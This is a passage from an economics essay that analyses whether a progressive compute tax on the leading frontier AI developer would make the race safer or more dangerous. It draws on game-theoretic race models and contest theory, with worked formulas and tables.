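When the lead is 0.2, for example, the second team gets 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 by staying behind. To win, it would have to cut its safety level to just under 0.05, so it would gain nothing by trying.

In this model, a tax that cut a lead of 0.4 by 10% would raise the risk of disaster from 50% to 55%, which is a large increase for a mild tax. The tax also wouldn't make the contest fairer. The leader wins whatever the size of its lead, so a handicap that leaves it in front doesn't improve its rivals' chances.

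How much a tax reduces safety depends on the size of the lead before the tax. A lead of 1.2 could shrink to 0.9 without any loss of safety. But public scores from June 2026 put OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models only about a week apart. If full precautions take a year, a one-week lead gives a safety level of about 0.02 and a 98% risk of disaster, even without a tax. I doubt many people believe that figure. But if the race is this close, a tax could remove almost no lead, and critics have to object instead that it would stop anyone from pulling away later.

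The formula also divides by enmity, so halving enmity does as much for safety as doubling the lead.

### When the better developer can lose

Much of this result comes from the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied two states instead of several teams and let luck play a part. If k is a state's score, capability minus safety, then

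chance that state 1 wins = exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m is decisiveness. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

For most values of m there is no simple formula for the two safety levels, but a computer can solve for them. The table shows the solutions when enmity is 0.8 and both sides know each other's capability.

| m | Chance of winning with a score 0.2 higher | Risk with a lead of 0.6 | Risk with a lead of 0.2 | Risk with no lead |
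|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% | 47% | 50% |
| 10 | 88% | 38% | 70% | 75% |
| No limit | 100% | 25% | 75% | 100% |

At m = 5 or more, a smaller lead means more risk, as the critics argue. Most of the increase comes as the lead falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and at m = 5 the last step to a tie adds only three points.

At m = 2 the pattern reverses, and only the race with the large gap carries any risk. The leader takes every precaution, but the laggard cuts its safety level to 0.89. Because the laggard is unlikely to win, it gives up little by making its own win more dangerous.

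In a dead heat, a competitor that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so this raises its expected payoff by mεes/4. But it wins half the time, and each win is now less likely to be safe, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = 2/(me). With enmity at 0.8, this value is at least 1 whenever m is 2.5 or less, and two evenly matched rivals then take no risks.

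Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could say how much an extra year of work would achieve, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government spent heavily and became less cautious. The example fits the model, but the war changed much else in those years, so we can't conclude from it that decisiveness caused the higher spending and reduced caution.

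The critics' argument holds only if decisiveness and enmity are both fairly high. Frontier AI may be more like the atomic bomb in 1942 than in 1940, because developers can predict fairly well how more compute will improve a model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one. But the prize may be a market in which the second-best developer keeps plenty of customers. That would lower enmity, because a developer would lose less when a rival succeeded.

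Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster, which is realistic for AI, since a developer in second place still trains and runs its own models. Safety levels then fall further, because each developer gets only part of the benefit of its own caution but is the only one that caution slows down.

### When some developers pay more for compute

Both of these models take capability as given, so neither has room for a tax on compute. The nearest thing to a model of a size-graded tax comes from Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Their developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

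performance: p = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety: s = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × p^(−θ)

B and A measure how productive a developer is at each kind of work, and β and α measure how quickly results improve with more compute. θ measures the strength of the safety–speed tradeoff. When θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe.

In this model, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 3 means a three-in-four chance of avoiding one. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, as under the plain-shares rule. The winner gets a prize of 1 if nobody causes a disaster, and everyone takes a loss if somebody does. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, but Jensen and colleagues also tried a version in which only the winner can.

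They solved the model by computer. The program starts with a spending plan for each developer, finds each one's best reply to the others' plans, and repeats this until the plans stop changing. They then tested each claim on many combinations of parameter values. They describe the results as robust observations about the model, not mathematical proofs.

For identical developers, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a price rise makes every developer halve the compute it uses for safety and for performance. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19%, because the systems are weaker and therefore much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 16%, because the loss of safety work matters more. So even a flat tax on compute could make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on a number that nobody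 has measured for frontier systems. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety improves with scale on certain tests, but say there is far less research on this than on performance.

In the next case, one developer is twice as productive at performance as its rival, and a subsidy halves the price of compute for one of them. When the tradeoff is strong, subsidising the more productive developer is better, because its larger advantage relieves some of the competitive pressure and it spends more on safety. Subsidising its rival brings the two closer together and gives both more reason to spend less on safety.

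When the tradeoff is weak and either developer can cause a disaster, the ranking reverses. Both developers are then willing to invest in safety, and a larger gap mainly pushes the weaker one to invest less in it. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1, including every case where capability makes safety harder.

A tax on the frontrunner combines a general price rise with a subsidy for its rival, so it is not the exact opposite of a subsidy for the frontrunner. Suppose compute costs 1 for both developers and a tax doubles the frontrunner's price, so it pays 2 while the laggard still pays 1. Doubling the price for both and then subsidizing half of the laggard's price would produce the same prices.

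When the tradeoff is strong, these two parts have opposite effects on safety. The general price rise should make the race safer, as it does when developers are identical. The subsidy makes it less safe, since Jensen and colleagues found that when θ is very high the best policy is to subsidise nobody. Their results therefore suggest that a flat tax at the frontrunner's rate would be safer than a graduated one. The results don't settle whether a graduated tax is safer than no tax, which the critics deny, and the paper doesn't calculate the effect of a tax on the leader alone.

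The invented schedule would also have a weaker effect than the paper's subsidies, because it makes the rival's next unit about a fifth cheaper than the frontrunner's, while the subsidies halve the price.

The comparison fails completely for very large taxes and subsidies. If one developer's compute becomes almost free, the probability of a safe outcome approaches 100%, because its rivals can't compete and it can do as much safety work as it likes. A punitive tax on the frontrunner can also put the laggard far ahead, but it doesn't make anyone's safety work cheaper. Small subsidies can do harm even though very large ones help, and Jensen and colleagues warn against judging moderate policies by extreme cases.

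The model leaves out some things that matter for a tax. Developers cannot enter or leave the race, although a heavy tax might drive one out and an exemption might bring others in. The prize is the same size however good the winning system is. Compute costs the same whether a developer uses it for performance or safety. A tax on capability training that exempted safety research would make safety relatively cheaper, which would probably be better for safety than the across-the-board price rise in the model.

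In this model, favouring the more careful developer does not always make the race safer, which weakens the argument, sometimes made by critics of the tax, that the frontrunner is more careful than its rivals. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its competitor can reduce overall safety, because the competitor cuts corners to keep up. But when only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer wrongly believes that safety is very easy, subsidising the other is better.

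### Races without a frontrunner

In the evolutionary models of this race, no developer starts with a lead. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues simulated a population of developers that imitate whichever strategy is earning more. A safe developer pays for precautions and advances at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and advances at speed v > 1, but loses everything with probability q. The first to finish takes a large prize, and developers that finish together share it.

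When the prize is near and large, income earned along the way hardly matters. Two safe developers each get half the prize. Two unsafe ones also share it, and they reach it v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − q. Universal caution is therefore better for everyone when (1 − q)v is less than 1, which means

q > 1 − 1/v

For caution to spread by imitation, it must also do well against carelessness, and a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets none of the prize. Han and colleagues show that caution spreads only when

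q > 1 − 1/(3v)

If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, everyone is better off being careful once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%, but developers still become careless unless the risk exceeds 78%.

This supports the general claim that competition can drive out safety, but it can't show the effect of a narrower lead, because all the developers are equally capable. It also depends on the prize being close. When the prize is very far away, careful developers do well, and at low levels of risk developers are too cautious.

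*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) adds inequality to the model by placing the same kinds of developer on networks, where each competes only with its neighbours and imitates them. On a square grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the results hardly changed. On networks where most developers had few links and a few hubs had many, unsafe development became less common under almost all conditions, although a race that could be won soon still needed some regulation.

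In that kind of race, the hubs tended to be safer than other developers. The usual explanation in network models is that neighbours copy a successful hub. If the hub is careless, its competitors soon become careless too and it earns less, whereas a careful hub keeps its advantage when they copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made the best-connected developers permanently safe, many others became safe too.

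One of their tests looks a little like a progressive tax. They divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, which removed the financial advantage of being a hub (a developer that competes in many places), and the improvement in safety almost disappeared. A critic could cite this as evidence that levelling is dangerous. But hubs are no more capable than other developers, so the test resembles a tax on companies that operate in many markets, such as Google, more than a tax on the developer with the best model.

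### What closeness itself explains

Economists now largely agree that competition can reduce safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and credits Armstrong and colleagues with showing that the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives. But that finding concerns the size of the prize and would hold whatever the gap between developers, so the case against the tax needs evidence about how the gap itself affects safety.

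When all capabilities are public in Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams add danger only because they tend to bring the top two closer together. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.8, going from two teams to five shrinks the average gap between the top two from a third to a sixth and raises the average risk of disaster from 59% to 79%. A tax that narrowed the gap without changing the number of teams would raise the risk in the same way.

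The risk also depends on what the developers know about each other. With two teams and the same assumptions, the average risk is 59% when both teams know each other's capability and their own, 63% when each knows only its own, and 37.5% when neither knows even that. In the last two cases, the actual gap between the teams can't influence their decisions because neither team knows what it is.

Secrecy wouldn't make the tax harmless, because developers would still know that the tax existed. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk rises in all three cases when the range of possible capabilities narrows, since cutting corners is then more likely to decide the race. If a tax reduced the range from 1 to 0.9, the risk when nobody knows anything would rise from 37.5% to about 44%. This is a strong point for the critics, because the danger doesn't depend on rivals being able to measure the gap.

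The case that a closer race is less safe is weaker when the race lasts longer than one move. The models by Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Jensen and their respective colleagues are all one-shot, so developers can't watch one another and coordinate over time. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) makes the same point about Armstrong's model. Real developers can slow down for as long as their rivals do, and speed up again if one cheats.

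*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models such restraint and gives a reason to welcome a smaller gap. Two firms decide how fast to advance, and their research exposes both to a common risk of disaster. A firm that breaks the shared pace can secretly build a lead before its rival can react. The longer it can hide its progress, the larger that lead and the stronger the temptation to break the pace. A tax that made it more expensive to pull ahead quickly might make restraint easier to maintain. Secrecy is harmful in this model, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model teams are safest when they know nothing.

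Closing a gap completely may also have a different effect from closing part of it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that each choose whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't gamble, and the shared risk rises if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is already fairly close, it gambles because that is its only chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. The laggard's behaviour in this second case also fits the finding of a laboratory race, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

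On this account, the most dangerous effect of a tax would be to bring a distant competitor close enough to win. The leading American developers were already almost level in late 2026, so narrowing the gap between them slightly probably matters less than the effect on developers several months behind. A tax that slowed the leaders and exempted everyone smaller could give the developers further behind their first realistic chance of winning, and therefore a reason to take risks.

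A narrower gap could also make it harder to end the race by agreement. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. When the rewards for being first are high, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is the right size. Jensen and colleagues summarise this as requiring that the two not be too close. If they are, the laggard has little reason to accept because it has a good chance of winning, and the leader has little to offer.

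## The case that taxing the leader slows the whole race

Critics of the tax assume that one developer already leads, while supporters of the third position, a tax on leading itself, consider the earlier period when developers are still deciding how hard to race. They argue that most of the benefit would come before anyone paid the tax, because developers that expected it would hurry less.

Even the model that critics rely on most allows for this. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, with enmity at 0.8, a tax that cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.36 lowered the leader's safety level from 0.5 to 0.45. Suppose the tax also takes a fraction t of what the winner gains from a working AI. The second team then has less reason to overtake, so the leader can afford more precautions. Repeating the earlier calculation with this change gives

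leader's safety level = (1 − t)Δ / (e − t)

A progressive tax may narrow the lead and shrink the reward for leading, and in this model these have opposite effects on safety. At a lead of 0.36, a 29% tax on the winner's gain restores the safety level to 0.5, and a higher tax makes the race safer than it was before the tax.

### A tax on the winner

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, made an early case for taxing the winner. They modelled a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intelligence on every kind of problem, as an all-pay contest, in which losers pay too. If two teams spend x₁ and x₂, then

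chance that team 1 wins = a₁x₁ / (b₁ + x₁ + x₂)

where a₁ is the best chance that the team's technology could ever give it, and b₁ measures how hard the research is. It is possible that nobody wins. Each team wants the highest chance of winning it can get without expecting to lose money.

Suppose the prize is worth $100bn and b is $10bn for both teams, while a is 0.8 for the stronger team and 0.6 for the weaker one. A team breaks even when the two teams' total spending reaches a times the prize, minus b, which is $70bn for the stronger team and $50bn for the weaker one. The stronger team therefore spends $70bn, and the weaker team stays out because it can't cover its costs at that level. With more teams, only those tied for the highest break-even point take part. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that an AGI race would never have many serious entrants, perhaps half a dozen.

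Naudé and Dimitri recommend taxing whoever builds AGI, at a rate that rises from zero for the safest system to 100% for the most dangerous. They argue that the tax would lower investment, which makes it less likely that anyone builds a dangerous AGI. In their example, a 50% tax halves the prize and cuts the stronger team's spending from $70bn to $30bn. If the tax is above 87.5%, that team gives up.

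The tax cuts investment by $40bn only because it applies to any winner. If a government taxed only the present leader at 50%, investment would fall by $20bn, because the weaker team would enter in its place and spend $50bn. A tax on the leader alone achieves even less if the stronger team wants profit more than victory. In that case, the stronger team spends only $15bn without a tax, and the weaker one spends $35bn. A 10% tax on the stronger team's prize moves $5bn of spending to its rival and leaves the total at $50bn.

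This model leaves out safety work, so the claim that less investment is safer is a separate assumption. Naudé and Dimitri also propose prizes for intermediate results, which would raise investment in their model, while the tax would lower it. In practice, the tax would come due only after somebody had built AGI, when the winner may be too powerful to tax or the damage may already be done. A tax on large training runs would come due during the race, but developers would owe it whether or not they won.

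### How much of the speed comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan tried to estimate how much slower the race would be if arriving first brought no reward. In his model, identical developers each keep 5% of their compute for safety and choose how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. They race through a takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety knowledge time to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the stakes of all of them.

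A developer's chance of winning is a logit function of the arrival dates, T, in months:

chance of developer 1 = e^(−κT₁) / (e^(−κT₁) + e^(−κT₂) + e^(−κT₃))

Only the gaps between dates matter, and κ measures how decisive they are. At Gan's value of 0.075, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5. Every surviving developer has a business worth B, and the winner also gets a prize worth Π. Gan uses π for the prize's share of the total value at stake. With three developers and a prize of 3B, π is one half.

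Suppose a developer is considering whether to take a month longer. Let V be the percentage by which the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise if everyone did so. With N developers, each is responsible for one Nth of the danger, so its own delay achieves only V/N. The delay costs it r, which here is the monthly discount rate, because its rewards come later. It also costs κ(N − 1)π/N, because the developer's odds of winning the prize get worse. The developer accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as these two costs together, which means

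V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the racing hurdle. With three developers and a discount rate of 0.25% a month, it is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, which requires all developers to choose the same research share, the hurdle is only 0.25% a month. The common rule takes all of V into account, and the prize drops out because one of the developers wins it at any speed.

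| Three developers | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing for a prize of B instead of 3B | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| No reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The row with the smaller prize is closest to Naudé and Dimitri's tax. If a government took two thirds of the winner's prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 49%.

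Slowing only one developer reduces the risk less than a common rule does. When one of the three cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule at the same level would achieve. A tax that held back only the frontrunner would probably have a similarly limited effect on the rest of the race.

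These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed racing developers put half their compute into research and chose κ to match. This attributes to the prize all the speed that discounting and shared risk can't explain. The model also leaves out revenue from customers during the race, which is one of the main reasons real developers want better models. If they could earn it, they would be unlikely to cut research to a third of one percent just because speed no longer won a prize.

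The size of the prize effect also depends on whether developers already have to take full account of the danger they create. If they don't, removing the reward for speed closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If they do, removing it closes only 39%. These shares fall to 69% and 20% when the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes developers choose the assumed level of research.

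### Narrowing the lead and shrinking the prize

Because Gan's developers are identical, his results don't show how a leader and a laggard would respond to a tax. His payoff formula can be used to estimate this. The figures below are an illustration and do not come from his paper. They apply his κ of 0.075 and his prize of 3B to two developers. If p is a developer's chance of winning, arriving a month earlier raises its payoff by about

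κΠp(1 − p) / (Πp + B)

The formula leaves out the 0.25% a month from discounting, which does not depend on the lead. It also leaves out the extra danger, so it measures only how much incentive the prize gives each developer to speed up.

| Lead | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's gain from a month | Laggard's gain from a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 86% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| 12 months | 71% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
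| 6 months | 61% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| None | 50% | 2.25% | 2.25% |

Gaining or losing a month changes a developer's chance of winning most when the developers are level. It matters less to a leader in percentage terms because the leader already expects to do well.

If a tax shrinks a 12-month lead to six months, the leader has more reason to hurry, and the laggard has about as much as before. If the tax removes the lead, the leader's gain from hurrying rises from 1.5% to 2.25%, while the laggard's falls only slightly. When the lead is longer than about nine months, narrowing it gives both developers more reason to hurry.

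Taking away the reward for leading, by contrast, reduces the gain to zero for both developers at any distance. This happens if the prize is zero or if the winner no longer depends on who arrives first.

A real tax would probably do some of both. With these values, a tax that shortens the leader's 12-month lead by one month must also take about 13% of the prize to avoid making the leader keener to speed up. A tax that eliminates the lead must take about 57%. Supporters of the third position therefore need a tax that takes a large share of the prize for each month of lead it removes.

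Taxing training runs at ordinary rates is unlikely to slow the frontrunner. When the two developers are level, a month's head start adds about 1.9 percentage points to the chance of winning, which is worth $19bn if the prize is $1 trillion. Under the hypothetical tax schedule, the frontrunner would owe an extra $0.4bn on its next unit of compute. If that unit would bring the finish a month closer, the developer would almost certainly still buy it. The tax would matter more if the prize were much smaller, or if investors were already reluctant to pay for another unit.

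Part of the prize may also be impossible to tax. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between powers in which whoever comes second loses its military and political independence as well as a market. A catastrophe would hurt both sides whoever caused it, so each faces the same danger whether it moves first or second, and fear of disaster doesn't slow either down. Sharing the prize would slow them, but a national tax can share only the commercial part.

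### When nobody can get ahead

Publishing every capability finding immediately would end Gan's race without any tax. All the developers would work from the same knowledge and arrive on the same date, so research could no longer improve anyone's odds. Each developer's benefit from its own research would also shrink to match the share of the danger it takes into account. With three developers, each one's research would have a third of its former effect on its own arrival date, and each developer already counted only a third of the danger. The hurdle would therefore fall to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule.

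This is consistent with the finding that close races are dangerous. Sharing everything makes the race as close as it can be, but it also stops developers from pulling ahead by cutting corners, which developers that are merely level can still do. Gan notes that real publication falls short of full sharing. Developers keep some research private, foreign rivals can read what they publish, and a delay before publication restores part of the head start. With a four-month delay, for example, the developer that made the discovery would keep odds about 1.35 times as good as a rival's.

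Removing the reward for being first can also make developers too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it privately first. An early release wins a larger share of the market. When private tests are reliable, that advantage can push both firms to release too soon, and reducing it brings their decisions closer to what is best for them jointly.

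When private tests are poor and two firms' systems are similar, one firm's release shows the other whether its own system is safe. Each firm then prefers that the other go first, so both may release later than would be best for them jointly. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. People who expect an irreversible disaster would worry much less about a late release.

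### Whether the brackets would add competitors

Brackets that exempt small developers might bring more of them into the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI's arrival. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, because each firm has more rivals that could reach AGI first. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

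More resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but their effect on its safety changes when the number of firms passes a critical level. A firm expects to gain from achieving AGI until that level is reached, after which it expects AGI to do it more harm than good but races anyway. Dziuda explains in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit the firm even if it stayed out, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

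When only a few firms are developing AGI, extra resources can make it safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. Taxing those firms would then delay AGI and make it more dangerous when it arrived. If many firms were competing, the same tax would delay AGI and make it safer. Nobody knows whether the industry today has few enough firms for such a tax to make AGI more dangerous.

Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached a different result about the number of developers. In his model, from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more competitive, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Only the loosest developer affects the risk, so any developer that is stricter loses market share without making anyone safer. They all end up equally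 loose, at a level that depends on the developer that values winning most.

In Polborn's model, the benefit of loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This is 1/4 with two developers, 2/9 with three and 3/16 with four, since a small advantage is less likely to decide a race with more entrants. If the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe, a race between two developers is the most dangerous. The model also gives a reason to tax whoever wins instead of only the frontrunner, because cutting the frontrunner's prize changes nothing if another developer wants to win more than the frontrunner does.

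The main difference between the two models is that Polborn's has no fixed stock of resources to divide. His developers get a stronger AI by removing restrictions, which costs them nothing directly. A race limited by chips and electricity is closer to the later model. Gan also finds that risk is lower with fewer developers. As their number rises from two to three to four, the racing hurdle goes from 5.0% to 8.3% to 10.6% a month, and the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 75% to 81%. That calculation assumes that each developer brings its own compute and that adding developers doesn't change the total danger at any given research share. When Gan instead made every extra developer an extra source of danger, the risk still rose with their number.

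An exemption doesn't directly make a small developer's training cheaper than it was before the tax, but it can help indirectly, because chips may get cheaper if the largest companies buy fewer, and first place looks easier to reach. In the example based on Naudé and Dimitri, a 25% tax on only the stronger team's prize lowers that team's break-even point to $50bn, the same as the weaker team's, and both can then take part.

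But most developers would lose the exemption before they reached the front. The brackets might therefore leave more small developers in business and fewer at the front, which would not cause the kind of fragmentation that makes these races dangerous. Developers that need unusually little compute, such as DeepSeek, would be exceptions, because they could compete near the front while paying little or no tax.

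The tax's effect also depends on what happens to the chips that the leaders give up. If smaller rivals use them to train competing models, the same resources are split among more firms, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe. If the chips serve customers instead, or are never built, the developers in the race have fewer chips to train with overall.

The Harris School of Public Policy quotes Dziuda as saying that the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources". She suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and speed. A fixed licence fee would fit that advice better than a progressive tax that exempts start-ups.

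## Whether a handicap on the leader raises or lowers total effort

Supporters of a tax on the leader expect it to slow the race, while critics expect it to speed the race up by making it closer. In contest theory, the same tax can raise or lower total effort, depending mainly on how decisive the race is. It also matters whether the rule takes the leader's money or only marks down its results.

### The idea that levelling raises effort

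The theory began with Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), which studied employers who pay workers by rank, so that whoever produces more gets the larger of two prizes. Output depends on both effort and luck. When two workers are evenly matched, a little extra effort often decides who wins, so both have a good reason to make it, but when one is much better, extra effort by either rarely changes the result.

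A head start for the weaker worker restores the incentive. Let V be the value of one more unit of output, Δ the difference in output between the two when each works as hard as is worthwhile, and h the head start. To get that much work out of them, the employer needs a gap between the two prizes of

prize gap = V / g(Δ − h)

where g measures how likely luck is to cancel exactly what remains of the better worker's advantage. In the usual case g is largest when h equals Δ, so a fully levelled contest gets the same work from the smallest gap in prizes.

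*Rank-Order Tournaments* predicts that a competitive labour market would only partly level a contest between unequal workers. If the better worker would produce 10 and the other 6, a head start of 4 for the weaker worker would make the match even, but the market would settle on about 2. The better worker adds more to the firm's output, and if the handicap were larger, would rather compete against people of equal ability.

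Lazear and Rosen looked for the efficient amount of effort, but later theorists mostly looked for the largest amount, and they often let the organiser multiply each contestant's effort by a weight before comparing scores. Kofi Nti showed in 2004 that, for two contestants under the plain-shares rule, the weights that produce the most effort cancel the favourite's advantage. *Competition among Pairwise Lottery Contests* (Deng, Gan and colleagues, 2023) finds that organisers who compete with each other for contestants also choose weights that give both sides an even chance. Goel and Goyal write in *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) that work by Qiang Fu and Zenan Wu and by Jörg Franke and colleagues implies that an organiser who can choose the weights freely gains nothing by adding head starts. Their own, simpler proposal is for the organiser to promise to award ties to the weaker contestant,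 which makes both contestants try harder.

Fully levelling a contest does not always maximise total effort. In 2012, René Kirkegaard found that when contestants don't know each other's exact ability, a head start for the weaker one raises total effort, but that also giving that contestant's effort less weight can raise the total further. Mikhail Drugov and Dmitry Ryvkin have described contests in which inequality between the players increases total effort.

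A government that wants developers to slow down has the opposite aim, so a handicap that raises total effort would work against it. A tax is also a different tool from a weight on the leader's score. The weight only lowers the leader's chance of winning, whereas a tax takes money the leader would otherwise have spent on compute.

### Two ways to remove the same advantage

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100 under the plain-shares rule, which theorists call a lottery contest. A unit of effort costs the leader 1 and the laggard 2, perhaps because the laggard pays more for its chips. If their efforts are x₁ and x₂, then

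leader's expected payoff = 100x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − x₁

laggard's expected payoff = 100x₂ / (x₁ + x₂) − 2x₂

Each developer adds effort until another unit would bring in exactly what it costs. For the leader, another unit raises the chance of winning by x₂/(x₁ + x₂)², and for the laggard by x₁/(x₁ + x₂)². They therefore stop when

100x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 1 and 100x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 2

Dividing one equation by the other shows that the leader puts in twice as much effort as the laggard. Substituting this back gives efforts of 22.2 and 11.1. For any costs c₁ and c₂, the same steps give

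total effort = 100 / (c₁ + c₂)

An alternative to a tax that doubles the leader's cost is a rule that halves the leader's score, such as a government tender that marks down bids from the most advanced developer. Under this rule, the leader must put in two units, at a total cost of 2, to earn one point, so its points cost as much as the laggard's.

| Rule | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total effort | Leader's chance of winning |
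|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 67% |
| Tax doubles the leader's cost | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 50% |
| Leader's score is halved | 25.0 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 50% |

Both rules make the contest even, but the tax cuts total effort by a quarter, while the score rule raises it by an eighth. Each developer spends 25 under either rule, up from 22.2, because money does more to change the result of a close contest. Total effort differs because half of the leader's 25 goes to the government under the tax, while all of it buys effort under the score rule.

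So in a lottery contest, a closer race makes developers spend more, as the critics say, but less of that spending goes into the race, as the supporters say. The formula for total effort shows that the second effect is always larger here, since any tax raises c₁ and therefore lowers the total. A milder tax also lowers total effort. Under the invented schedule, the frontrunner and its nearest rival paid marginal rates of 40% and 10%. At those rates, the costs become 1.4 and 2.2, total effort falls from 33.3 to 27.8, and the leader's chance of winning falls from 67% to 61%.

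The laggard's effort rises only from 11.1 to 12.5 as the tax removes the leader's advantage. If the tax goes further and triples the leader's cost, the laggard becomes the favourite and its effort falls to 12, while the former leader's effort falls to 8.

A score handicap can also be too large. If the organiser counts only a quarter of the leader's effort, the laggard becomes the favourite by the same margin the leader had, and total effort returns to 33.3.

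### When the highest effort always wins

The same tax has the opposite effect in an all-pay auction, the most decisive contest possible. Whoever puts in the most effort is certain to win, and the losers can't recover the effort they put in.

With the same prize and costs, the laggard will never go above 50 units, because 50 units cost it the whole prize. The leader could put in 50 and win every time, keeping a profit of 50. But if the laggard knew that, it would put in nothing, and the leader would be wasting most of its effort. No fixed pair of efforts is stable, so each developer has to be unpredictable. Che and Gale (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, solved this contest for rivals with different costs. In the example, their solution is

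chance that the leader's effort is x or less = 2x / 100

chance that the laggard's effort is x or less = (50 + x) / 100

for any x up to 50. The leader's effort is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50, so it averages 25. The laggard stays out half the time and otherwise does the same, so it averages 12.5. The total is 37.5, and the leader wins three times out of four.

Each developer's pattern of effort must leave its rival nothing to gain by changing its own. The leader's pattern therefore depends on the laggard's cost, which is why the 2 appears in the first formula. A tax that doubles the leader's cost leaves its average effort at 25. The laggard's average doubles to 25, because it no longer faces a rival with lower costs and so no longer stays out of the race. Total effort rises from 37.5 to 50.

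A tax above 100% makes the leader the weaker contestant, and total effort then collapses.

| Leader's cost per unit, with tax | Total effort in the lottery contest | Total effort in the all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tax) | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| 1.4 | 29.4 | 42.5 |
| 2 (parity) | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 18.8 |

In the all-pay auction, total effort is highest at a tax of 100%, returns to its untaxed level at about 143%, and falls below that level at higher rates. A government that wanted to keep effort low in such a race would have to tax very heavily or not at all.

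Real races fall between these two contests. The power r, which measures decisiveness, is 1 in the lottery contest and infinite in the all-pay auction. The next table shows the effect of the parity tax at intermediate values. Without the tax, the laggard sometimes stays out once r passes about 1.4. When r is 2 or more, average efforts are the same as in the all-pay auction.

| r | Chance of winning with twice the rival's effort | Total effort without the tax | Total effort with the parity tax |
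|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| 1.25 | 70% | 39.1 | 31.3 |
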